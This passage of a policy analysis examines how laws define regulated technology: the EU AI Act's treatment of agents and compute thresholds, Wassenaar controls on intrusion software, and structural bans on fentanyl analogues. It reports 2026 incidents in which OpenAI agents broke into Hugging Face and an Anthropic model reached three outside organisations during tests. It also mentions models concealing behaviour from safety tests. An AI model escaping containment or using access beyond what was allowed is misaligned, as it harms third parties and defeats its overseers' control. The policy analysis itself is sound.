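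## The EU AI Act: a law that chose not to name techniques

The British and American bills may never pass, but the European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. The first draft defined AI by a list of development techniques, including reinforcement learning. Legislators dropped the list, and the final Act has no category for agents. For the most powerful models, it relies on a compute threshold, the main alternative to a design rule.

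### From a list of techniques to a functional definition

In the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, an AI system was software developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), a working paper with comments from three governments, reproduces the wording. Annex I had three groups:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
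- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written down
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

An inspector could have applied this definition by finding out how the developer built the software. But it was too broad. A spreadsheet that fits a line to past sales uses a statistical approach to make predictions, so it would arguably have counted as AI. The list could also have gone out of date, although the proposal let the Commission amend it as technology changed.

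In its December 2022 position, the Council, which represents the member states, removed the third group. It wanted clearer criteria for telling AI from simpler software, according to *Council of EU*, the European Commission's summary of the position.

The final Article 3(1) does not list techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The system must also be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and it "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Those two phrases exclude very little, because even a low level of autonomy qualifies and "may" makes adaptiveness optional. Whether a system is covered therefore depends almost entirely on whether it "infers".

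The Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. Negotiators wanted to match the definition used by international bodies, notably the OECD, and to exclude traditional software that follows rules defined only by people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adds that a technology-neutral definition spares legislators from updating the law whenever AI architectures change. However, such a definition makes it less clear whether borderline systems count as AI. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) says that it cannot provide an exhaustive list of AI systems.

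Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as examples of techniques that make inference possible. A company unsure whether its program "infers" will therefore look at how its engineers built it.

This history is weaker evidence against banning an agent design than it first appears. Legislators rejected Annex I's list of techniques as a definition of AI in general. The list set the scope of a whole law, which mostly imposes duties rather than bans, so it had to cover every kind of AI and exclude ordinary software. A ban on one design only has to describe that design, which is much easier.

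### What the Act regulates instead

Article 5 bans certain practices, mostly because of their purpose or effect. An employer may not use AI to recognise workers' emotions, except for safety or medical reasons. A shop that used the same software on its customers would not break this ban, but the software would count as high-risk. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined €35 million or 7 per cent of its annual turnover.

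Two of the prohibitions do depend partly on method. One bans building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately, and the other bans predicting that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Because of the word "solely", a developer could try to avoid the second ban by adding one more input, such as the person's past convictions, and arguing that the program no longer relied on profiling alone.

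Outside Article 5, most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its supplier intends it for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

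General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have separate rules. The Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider may still train and sell that model, but must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which according to *Recital 111* include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it has access to. This is the closest the Act comes to regulating agency. But the criterion applies to a model, and a model has no tools until someone connects it to a scaffold. A regulator would have to decide whether to count only the tools the provider supplies or every tool a customer could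 add.

### How the Act treats an agent

Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent meets every part of the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). If one company builds an agent on another company's model, the model's provider has the duties for general-purpose models, and the company that built the agent has the duties for AI systems.

The Act's requirements for an agent depend on what it is used for and whose rights it affects. An agent that reads documents, ranks them and sends emails is high-risk if the documents are job applications, and its provider must then meet the full set of requirements. If the documents are invoices from suppliers, it usually isn't high-risk. If a company that uses the agent for invoices later uses it to judge whether customers can repay a loan, it becomes high-risk, even though nobody has changed its code.

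A capable agent can therefore escape most of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending-machine business. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Running a small shop is not one of the eight areas, so such an agent would probably not be high-risk, even if it controlled a company's money and had misused it before.

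Where the high-risk rules apply, they can exclude a design without naming it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. For example, a recruitment agent might keep notes on past candidates and gradually change how it ranks new ones. To comply, the provider would have to record and limit those changes or remove the memory. A rule like this stays effective as technology changes better than a list of banned components does, because any replacement for the notes would have to meet the same requirement. However, it only protects people affected by the listed uses.

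Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's basic assumptions fit agents badly. The Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the law can divide responsibility neatly between companies. All three assumptions hold less well for an agent that acquires new tools and delegates work to other agents.

EU officials have so far given little guidance on agents. On its information site for companies, the European Commission described its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary". As of early 2026, Nannini and colleagues found no guidance on agents or their use of tools from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. In November, the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing whether its work should cover agents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter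 #115*.

### Training compute as a trigger

The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out the answer before training begins. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of adjustable weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Osogami applies it to Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens:

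6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

That is more than three times the EU's threshold. Applying a computation threshold does not require anyone to judge the model's goals, how far ahead it plans or whether it behaved honestly in a test. Cohen's objection to safety tests therefore does not apply, since a model cannot hide how much computation its developer used.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but not to decide what precautions they need. The same year, Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too quickly. Hooker wanted thresholds to change as data and training methods improved, and wanted regulators to test for specific risks as well.

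The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ was a political compromise. The Council had wanted 10²⁶ and the European Parliament something lower than 10²⁵, according to the Council's analysis. The Commission must adapt the threshold as technology changes, but it was still 10²⁵ when Nannini and colleagues described it in April 2026. The EU amended the Act in July. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* highlights later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more powers for the AI Office, but no new threshold.

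A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months. After two years, a model as able as one that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴, an eighth of the threshold. If the Commission lowered the threshold to keep up, the rule would also cover more models that are large but inefficient. Efficiency gains do not affect a design rule in this way, because an agent that maximises long-term reward has the same design however much computation its training took.

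Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a similar problem. A company could spend 5 × 10²⁵ operations training a large model and then 5 × 10²⁴ training a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model would be below the threshold even if it had much of the larger one's ability. Recital 111 counts the computation used to generate training data, so generating the large model's answers adds to the smaller model's total. The recital does not mention the much greater computation used to train the large model.

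Training compute also does not measure what an agent gains from computation while it runs. Osogami adds that many people can run the same agent at once, each with a different random search. If one search has a 1 per cent chance of finding a harmful shortcut, the chance that at least one of 100 independent searches will find it is 63 per cent. An agent can also save its successful runs and retrain on them, which makes training harder to distinguish from use. Recital 111 refers to computation before deployment, so a provider could argue that later retraining does not count.

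The treatment of modified models is another weak point. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission suggested that a company modifying someone else's model should count as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations. A customer could turn a text predictor into a capable agent with a small fraction of that compute by using reinforcement learning, or with no training at all by adding a scaffold.

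The Commission's power to designate models on other grounds partly makes up for these gaps. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the AI Office to a model that seems dangerous. But a provider below the threshold has no duty to announce its model, so someone outside the company has to notice it first.

Outsiders also struggle to check the count. In November 2026, three civil society groups and Stuart Russell, one of Cohen's co-authors, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. According to Uuk, they complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

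These weaknesses matter much less for the EU's purpose than they would for a ban. If the threshold wrongly catches a harmless model, its provider can ask for an exemption and, without one, has to do some tests and paperwork. A ban using the same threshold would prohibit the model. Compute works well for choosing which developers must open their records to inspectors, who would need those records to apply a design rule.

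### Does the research exemption cover an agent that escapes?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how the exemption applied to models that escape their tests in this way.

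The companies' best argument is that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and nobody intended to try out the agents on Hugging Face. On this reading, a laboratory test that goes badly wrong is still a laboratory test, so the exemption gives the most protection to developers whose containment fails.

Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, rejects that outcome. He told MLex that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment and starts operating in the real world. The exemption exists to protect contained research, and an agent inside another company's servers is no longer contained.

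The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives this reading some support, since it exempts purely internal use only where that use is not essential to providing a product to others and does not affect people's rights. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the EU must update the Act if the exemption really is that broad.

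The exemption covers only the period before release, so OpenAI's position is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI could answer that it had never sold the version it was testing, which lacked the usual safeguards.

The dispute affects how to write a design ban, because most of the July agents ran on a model that no customer could buy. Lagodinsky argues that the risk "materializes with technological availability" rather than with public release. A ban that applied only to products on the market would not have covered that internal model. Cohen's proposal and the British draft avoid this problem by prohibiting development, but they need a separate rule for researchers who build small versions of a dangerous design to study it.

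By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its first step under the new enforcement powers was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies by early September. Constantin (2026), relaying a Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in October, after the AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Uuk reports that the Commission has since asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

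People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. They also described a possible case based on the companies' failure to assess risks during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission told Bloomberg only that it was assessing the replies.

A provider of a general-purpose model can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This appears to contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex that the AI Office can only impose fines and cannot keep a model off the European market. Scannell argues more convincingly that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

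### Applying the Act to the five test systems

None of the five test systems is illegal in itself under the Act. They differ in the duties that come with them.

| Test system | AI system under Article 3(1)? | Duties for the most powerful models | Duties that depend on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, because it learned how to choose moves | None | Almost none |
| Chatbot | Yes | Apply above 10²⁵ operations | Users must know they are dealing with AI |
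| Coding agent | Yes | Apply above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly transparency, unless its purpose is high-risk |
| Search-driven predictor | Yes, once it has its search program | Apply above 10²⁵ operations | Mainly transparency, unless its purpose is high-risk |
| Logistics optimiser | Probably not | None | None |

The change of definition affected the logistics optimiser most. Annex I named optimisation methods, so the optimiser would have been an AI system under the 2021 proposal. It probably falls outside the final definition because engineers wrote all its equations by hand.

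The Act's duties for powerful models apply only to general-purpose models, so they don't cover the chess engine, however many games it plays against itself. Cohen's compute limit would need a special exemption for the engine.

Like the two bills, the Act treats the coding agent and the search-driven predictor alike. But it also gives a chatbot's model the same duties as a coding agent's if both models used the same amount of computation, even though only the coding agent can run commands.

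The Act is weakest when a customer adds the search program to the bare predictor. Adding it uses no training compute, so the model is legally unchanged. The customer has built a new AI system, but has light duties if the system's purpose is to write accounting software. Most of the responsibility stays with the predictor's original provider, which has to anticipate what customers might build around its model and may never learn about this addition.

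## Export controls on intrusion software

The EU avoided defining AI by technique, but governments had already tried to regulate another kind of software by how it works. In December 2013, the 41 states then in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict exports of the tools behind commercial spyware. The Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its members set the list of controlled goods by consensus, and each then requires export licences under its own law.

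Spyware enters a phone or computer unnoticed and lets someone else monitor or control it. After the Arab Spring of 2011, journalists reported that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to governments in the region that were accused of serious human rights violations (Bromley and Maletta, *Export Controls and Spyware*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025). France and Britain proposed the new export controls, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*.

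### The definition

The controls depend on a definition of "intrusion software", which the US export licensing agency reproduced in a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Software must meet both parts:

- **Evading or defeating protection.** Its maker specially designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat protective countermeasures. One such countermeasure shuffles a program's position in memory so that an attacker cannot predict it.
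- **Taking data or altering execution.** It extracts data, changes data on the device, or diverts a program from its normal execution path so that the device runs instructions from outside.

The definition excludes debuggers, copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices, among others.

Most exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to get into a system, meet both parts of the definition. Suppose a document reader crashes when it opens a file with a very long title. An exploit could use that flaw to get round the memory shuffling and make the reader run an attacker's commands. A programmer could usually confirm this from the code, without knowing who wrote it or why. But the definition also misses some intrusions, because an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not need any intrusion software to copy the same files.

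Exporters needed a licence for systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and for the technology required to develop intrusion software, but not for the intrusion software itself. In export law, "technology" includes know-how, such as technical data and instructions. If a police force bought spyware, the program on the suspect's phone was the intrusion software, and the exporter needed a licence for the server that sent it commands.

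According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the drafters were trying to separate exploits from surveillance products, which take much more labour and much larger software systems to build. Their approach also protected victims, since a traveller with an infected phone was not exporting a listed item. But it confused readers, partly because the definition of intrusion software stood apart from the list of items that needed licences. The digital rights group Access Now called the controls "controversial and poorly understood".

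### How the definition caught defenders

People who protect computers also break into them. Penetration testers attack a client's network, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, then explain them to the software's maker so it can fix the flaw. These exploits defeat the same protections and alter programs in the same way as exploits written by spies.

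The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted this consequence when it proposed in May 2015 to add the controls to US law. It said that the new entries covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and that the technology entry covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

Under the technology entry, a researcher in Texas who emailed a German company to explain how an exploit worked would be exporting technology for developing intrusion software. But the 2013 list exempted technology available to the general public, as the blog post *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) noted. The researcher could therefore publish the explanation for everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to warn the company privately.

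The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to require a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than exports to or for the US government. It would look favourably on some applications, such as those for sales to the British or Australian government. But it would normally refuse a licence for any product that had or supported a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw that the software's maker has not had a chance to fix. The word "supported" mattered because many testing products let users load new exploits, and so could support a zero-day exploit even if the seller had never supplied one.

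### Withdrawal and renegotiation

The Bureau had asked whether its rule would harm legitimate research, and received almost 300 comments. According to its later account in the Federal Register, *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters wrote that the entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the intended products. Many objected to the burden of licensing legitimate work, and many warned that the technology entry could cripple security research. Members of Congress also raised concerns.

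The United States did not try to amend its proposal. As a member of the Arrangement, it had committed itself to controlling everything on the list, so it went back in 2016 and 2017 to negotiate changes to the list itself. In December 2017, the Arrangement published three:

- The phrase "command and control" replaced the broader references to operating intrusion software and communicating with it.
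- A note exempted technology that people exchange for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw so that someone can fix it, or for responding to a cyber incident.
- Another note exempted products that only provide basic software updates, since an ordinary updater also delivers new code to a device.

The first and third changes narrowed the technical description. The exemption for disclosure and incident response instead depends on why people share the information.

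| Activity across a border | 2013 text | 2017 text |
|---|---|---|
| A police force buys a server that controls infected phones | Covered | Covered |
| A security firm sells a product that tests networks with exploits | Covered | Possibly covered |
| A researcher privately explains an exploit to the software's maker | Covered | Exempt |
| A researcher sells the same explanation to a spyware company | Covered | Covered |
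| A researcher publishes the same explanation | Exempt | Exempt |

The researcher's explanation could be identical in all three cases. An inspector could not tell from the document alone whether sending it was lawful, and would also need to know who received it and for what purpose.

The 2017 changes left it unclear whether the controls cover penetration testing. Bromley and Maletta note that the changes did not explicitly exclude testing products or exploits, and that some governments appear to use the controls to regulate advanced versions of both. There is a reason to do so, since a criminal can use some testing products, unmodified, against an unwilling target.

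### The American rule of 2021

The Bureau published a new rule in October 2021. Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022) reported a delay, and the rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

The rule put the revised entries into US law and added a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets a company send the listed items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception generally doesn't cover sales to governments in countries that raise security concerns, or to many private customers in a smaller group of those countries. It also doesn't apply if the company knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from the system's owner, operator or administrator.

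So a seller can export the same testing product to a French consultancy without a licence if banks have hired the consultancy to attack their networks, but not if the seller has reason to know that the consultancy will attack their networks uninvited. Consent separates the two cases better than any feature of the code could. But relying on consent makes the rule harder to apply, because the seller has to investigate its customers and an inspector has to establish what the seller knew. The law firm DLA Piper called the exception "highly fact-specific" in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) and expected it to help with only a narrow set of exports.

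A 2023 US executive order restricts the government's own purchases of commercial spyware. Its definition covers commercial software suites that can gain remote access to a computer without the consent of its user, administrator or owner. This definition still depends on what the software can do, so a security-testing suite could arguably meet it even if every customer had permission to access the computers they tested.

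### Effect on the spyware trade

The controls have given governments records of the trade and the power to stop sales, which they have used. In 2017, EU member states granted 16 licences for intrusion software items and refused 13, according to figures compiled by Bromley and Maletta. If each figure counts separate applications, governments refused about 45 per cent. For mobile phone interception equipment, they granted 168 licences and refused 20, or about 11 per cent. The figures for other years don't break down refusals by type of item. The intrusion software licences may include some for testing products and exploits, so it is unclear how many were for spyware.

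Some companies moved work out of the states that applied the controls. FinFisher, which made the FinSpy spyware, reportedly moved this work to offices in states outside the Arrangement after the controls began. Other companies stayed and complied, and one European maker of network surveillance systems saw being subject to export controls as an advantage, because its government might give it more political and economic support.

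Relocation does not explain why the trade survived, however, because most known spyware makers work under these controls. Bromley and Maletta identified 43 makers in 18 states. Two were in China, and the other 41 were in states that have adopted the definition, either by belonging to the Arrangement or by applying its list or the EU's version of it. The count probably misses some companies in China and Russia, where sources are thinner.

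Governments can still license exports of intrusion software. Bromley and Maletta cite a report that Greece admitted licensing the company Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. The Wassenaar Arrangement leaves each decision to the exporting state, and its guidelines do not recommend weighing human rights when a state licenses dual-use goods. EU rules require states to weigh human rights for sales to foreign armies and police forces, but campaigners still criticise their licensing decisions. Companies can sell intrusion software items between EU member states without a licence.

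The United States has also acted against companies by name. It put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on a trade blacklist in 2021 and added Intellexa companies in 2023, so suppliers needed licences to send them American goods and technology. In 2024, it imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa. Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit these measures with a significant impact on the companies. A blacklist needs no technical definition, but the government has to update it as new companies and middlemen appear. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies the secrecy of brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy.

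### Gaps that remained in 2026

The definition was still on the Arrangement's list in December 2025 (Bromley and Brockmann 2026, *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls*). It has lasted because it describes general functions, such as defeating protection, and mentions particular techniques only as examples. But its scope remains uncertain. Some governments treat exploits as covered unless they are part of vulnerability disclosure, although the 2013 drafters tried to leave exploits out.

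The larger gaps come from the word "export". States disagree about whether a company exports spyware if it keeps the software on its own servers and lets a foreign customer operate it over the internet. A company that does the hacking itself and sends the customer only the stolen emails might not move any listed item across a border.

A catch-all power in EU law lets member states control exports of surveillance products that are not on the control list but may be intended for repression or serious human rights violations. Bromley and Brockmann found no reports that any member state had used this power since it came into force in 2021.

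The Arrangement is unlikely to close these gaps soon. Changes need consensus among its members, including Russia, and agreement on new technologies has become harder since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. France and Britain have instead led the Pall Mall Process, which produced a voluntary code for states in 2025. In November 2026, the United States joined them in backing voluntary guidelines for industry, which human rights groups consider inadequate (Starks 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*). In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) calls for a binding, enforceable framework.

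### Would an exemption by purpose work for AI agents?

The words "specially designed" already cause difficulty when exporters apply the controls to AI. A scaffold built solely to find and exploit flaws might well count as software specially designed to generate intrusion software. The coding agent among the five test systems probably would not, even if it wrote better exploits than the specialised product, because its developer trained it for programming in general. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Techdirt's *export controls* page describes, avoided the problem by applying to named models. Naming models is quick but doesn't cover later ones.

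A ban on an agent design would probably restrict defenders too, as the British draft's rule on reward could. Legislators might therefore follow the 2017 amendment and exempt agents built for defence or safety research, much as arms control treaties permit some dangerous materials for peaceful purposes.

That exemption suits hacking tools because their danger comes mostly from the user's intentions. Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger of these agents comes from the agent itself, and that a developer's good intentions do not reduce it. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability. An exemption for agent research would therefore have to depend on how securely researchers contain the agents, as well as why they build them.

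## Drugs and chemical weapons defined by molecular structure

Makers have escaped drug bans for decades by selling new molecules that the bans don't cover, even though drugs should be easier to define than hacking tools. A molecule has an exact structure that a laboratory can usually identify from a small sample, while the same code can serve an attacker or a defender. Legislators have tried banning substances by name, classes of related structures, anything similar to a listed drug, and anything with a certain effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines lists of chemicals with a rule about purpose.

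### Lists of named substances

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin. Fentanyl, a synthetic painkiller 50 to 100 times more potent than morphine, is in Schedule II because doctors prescribe it for severe pain.

Fentanyl has many close chemical relatives, called analogues. Between 2015 and early 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration issued eight emergency orders that added 17 of them to the schedules. DEA (2018) admitted that new ones kept appearing. Each time the agency listed one, manufacturers abroad changed the structure again, and traffickers sold the result as "noncontrolled". An emergency order typically took more than a year, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits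 federal programmes for Congress.

Lists do have advantages. A prosecutor only has to prove that the substance is the one named, and officials have considered the dangers of each entry. DEA still uses lists, and in August 2026 its *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) added three relatives of a compound found in the kratom plant.

### A class of related structures

In February 2018, the DEA placed "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I as a class. Congress made this permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*. The class covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule, unless another entry already covers it.

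A fentanyl molecule has a six-sided ring, called piperidine, at its centre. On one side is the phenethyl group, a short chain that ends in a second ring. On the other side, a nitrogen atom is bonded to a third ring, called the aniline ring, and to a three-carbon group called propionyl.

| Part of fentanyl | Change that keeps a molecule in the class |
|---|---|
| Ring at the end of the phenethyl group | Replacement by any other single ring |
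| Phenethyl group | Attachment of a group from a fixed list |
| Piperidine ring | Attachment of a group from a slightly longer list |
| Aniline ring | Replacement by any other single aromatic ring |
| Propionyl group | Replacement by another acyl group, the chemical family to which propionyl belongs |

Crotonyl fentanyl, for example, is identical to fentanyl except that a four-carbon crotonyl group replaces the propionyl group. Crotonyl is also an acyl group, so the molecule meets the definition's last condition, and one condition is enough. DEA's *Chemical names of previously controlled fentanyl related substances* classified it this way in April 2019, but crotonyl fentanyl had been illegal since the order of February 2018, because the class covers even molecules that nobody has named or made.

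The class has an exact boundary. Benzylfentanyl closely resembles fentanyl but falls outside the class, because the chain between two of its rings is one carbon atom shorter and none of the five changes shortens that chain. This gap is harmless, since DEA had once listed benzylfentanyl because of its structure and removed it when research found no evidence of abuse potential.

The class is also very large. If each of the five kinds of change offered only five options, there would be 6⁵ − 1, or 7,775, possible molecules. DEA considered it reasonable to expect all of them to share fentanyl's dangers, but nobody has tested most of them, and small changes in structure can greatly change a drug's effects. GAO notes that carfentanil, which has only six more atoms than fentanyl, is 100 times more potent. Naloxone resembles heroin in structure but reverses heroin overdoses. The Congressional Research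 Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports criticism that the class is too broad, because it may cover inactive substances, and also too narrow, because it omits dangerous opioids with other structures.

### What happened to new fentanyls

Makers introduced fewer new fentanyls after the class ban. The DEA identified 26 new analogues in the 25 months before its order and 12 in the 30 months after, so the rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The 12 later analogues were also rare. Police laboratories reported all of them together less than a quarter as often as they had reported one earlier analogue, acryl fentanyl, in 2016 and 2017.

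Laboratory reports of analogues that DEA had not listed by name fell 89 per cent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. This overstates the decline, because DEA had listed 11 common analogues by name shortly before it banned the class, which removed them from the later count. Those 11 accounted for 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. With them included, the later total is 5,852, a drop of only 17 per cent. GAO did not try to determine what caused the decrease.

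The class ban may well have discouraged traffickers from inventing new variants, but it did not make the drug supply safer, since they could still sell ordinary fentanyl, which was already illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* counts 895 people sentenced in federal courts for trafficking fentanyl in fiscal year 2019 and 3,639 in 2024. For fentanyl-related substances, it has figures only for 2019 and 2020, when the courts sentenced three people in total. Deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 20,000 in the year to January 2017 to more than 50,000 in the year to July 2020.

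### Substitution after class bans

China, where many of these drugs originate, has also banned whole classes: fentanyls in May 2019, synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, and nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, in July 2025. GAO compiled figures on fentanyls, and *Beyond Nitazenes* (Moens, 2026) reported laboratory figures on the opioids that followed.

| Measure | Before the Chinese ban | After |
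|---|---|---|
| US seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China | 352 in fiscal 2018 | 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020 |
| US seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from Mexico | 220 in fiscal 2018 | 669 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020 |
| Nitazene reports in Ohio | 761 in 2024 | 188 in 2025 |
| Nitazene reports in Florida | 190 in 2024 | 85 in 2025 |
| Orphine reports in the United States | 17 in 2024 | 165 in 2025 |

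Seizures from China nearly stopped, but the combined total for China and Mexico rose from 572 to 679. Criminal groups were importing ingredients and making fentanyl in Mexico. Seizures from China had also begun to fall well before the ban, perhaps because manufacturers expected it. In *China's tightened drug control measures bring major results* (Wang, 2025), a Chinese official said that China had received no foreign reports of fentanyl-related substances from China being seized since the ban. The ten American seizures do not necessarily contradict this, because US customs data do not separate ordinary fentanyl from its analogues.

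Nitazenes act on the same brain receptor as fentanyl, but the fentanyl class ban does not cover them because they have a different core structure. According to DEA's *Nitazenes*, researchers developed them in the 1950s, and no country ever approved them as medicines. *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, a medical review, suggests that illicit chemists found them by searching old research papers as DEA listed more fentanyl analogues. Nitazenes reached the United States in 2019. In *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses* (Green, 2026), the drug researcher David Zhu says the fentanyl class ban created "a regulatory vacuum" for them.

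Orphines, which have a third core structure, came next. *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026), an alert from the American forensic research centre CFSRE, describes them as the replacement for nitazenes after China banned nitazenes. One orphine, cychlorphine, is about ten times more potent than fentanyl. Tennessee alone had recorded 71 deaths involving orphines by November 2026.

The timing suggests substitution but does not prove that the bans caused it. The first orphine, brorphine, appeared in Europe around 2019, six years before China banned nitazenes as a class. The replacement was also incomplete in 2025. Nitazene reports fell by 573 in Ohio alone, while orphine reports rose by only 148 across the United States. The United Nations drugs office (UNODC) notes that test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes miss orphines, so poor detection may explain some of that difference.

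Similarly, partly synthetic cannabinoids emerged in 2022, the year after China banned the fully synthetic ones, according to *Investigation of the In Vitro and In Vivo Metabolism*, a 2026 chemistry paper.

China has become quicker to respond. It banned nitazenes as a class six years after fentanyls. Its ban on orphines followed 15 months later, taking effect on 1 October 2026 (Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances* (2026)). But Peter Reuter, a professor of criminology, told Moens that there was "no particular reason to think that it will stabilise".

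### Similarity to a banned drug

A law that covered anything similar to a banned drug would not need a chemical description of each class. The US Congress passed one in 1986, usually called the Federal Analogue Act. It treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it and it passes two tests:

- Its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
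- Its effect is substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug. An effect that the seller claims or intends also counts.

Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. Two molecules may share a core but differ in several attached groups, and the Act does not specify how much each difference matters. Prosecutors therefore need expert witnesses in every case, and GAO reports officials' concern that juries may disagree about whether the same substance is an analogue. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* adds that some synthetic drugs may fail the test because their effects are unpredictable or combine those of several kinds of drug.

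Defendants have often argued that the Act is unconstitutionally vague, meaning that it does not give people fair notice of what is illegal. Most courts have rejected the argument, but in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado found the Act too vague to apply to the stimulant AET. The government's own chemists had disagreed about whether AET's structure was substantially similar to that of a listed drug.

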